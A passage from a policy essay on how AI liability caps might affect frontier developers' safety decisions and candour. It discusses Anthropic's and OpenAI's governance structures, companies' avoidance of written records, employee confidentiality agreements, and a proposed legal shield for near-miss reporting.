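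Anthropic's trust binds the company more directly. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, so a liability cap shouldn't change which directors they choose. But most launches don't need the trust's approval. The mission can also support more than one decision. Anthropic gave safety reasons for dropping its unconditional promise to pause, so a strong moral motive doesn't guarantee a later release.

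OpenAI has the stricter rule on paper. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the operating company's directors and can replace them, and one of its committees can halt a release. As a condition of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, Delaware's attorney general required directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. Directors who followed this rule would ignore a liability cap when deciding whether a model was safe enough.

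The committee's independence is less certain because nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company at the time of the restructuring. The foundation also received about 26% of the company's shares, so it has more money for its charitable work when OpenAI grows. Google and Meta have no comparable structure, so under a liability cap their safety commitments would depend more on their executives' consciences and reputations.

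### What companies avoid writing down

Fear of lawsuits can also reduce safety without changing anyone's morals. Written warnings and specific promises can both help future plaintiffs, so lawyers may prefer spoken warnings and vague promises. Tobacco companies' lawyers even restricted research. If nobody records a danger or promises to act on it, the model is more likely to launch on time.

Two frontier developers have acted similarly in other parts of their business. Google taught employees to be careful about what they wrote and for years let many internal chats be deleted automatically. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, criticized how far it went to avoid leaving a paper trail. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told US senators that the company's lawyers had interfered with research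 on harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. Neither case concerned frontier models, but a company that has worried about its internal records being used in court will probably have the same worry about records on its models.

AI safety staff have mostly complained about obstacles to candor other than liability. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Coxon's complaint about executives who tone down their fears concerned reputation, not lawsuits, and Hubinger's public estimate of the risk of extinction shows that legal caution doesn't stop everyone from speaking publicly.

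A liability cap would reduce how much a damaging memo could cost a developer, which could encourage people to write more down. Written warnings are harder to ignore, so a cap might sometimes delay a release. But the effect could reverse if the cap didn't protect reckless companies. In a $500 billion disaster, a memo that proved recklessness would then cost the developer an extra $480 billion, so its lawyers would have even more reason to prevent people from writing such memos.

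Legislators could protect candid safety reporting without limiting damages. Since 2005, a federal law has kept much of what hospitals report to patient safety organizations out of court so that hospitals can learn from their mistakes. A similar rule could cover AI developers' reports of near misses. The rule would have to keep test results and ordinary business records available to victims, who would otherwise struggle to prove that a developer knew of the danger.
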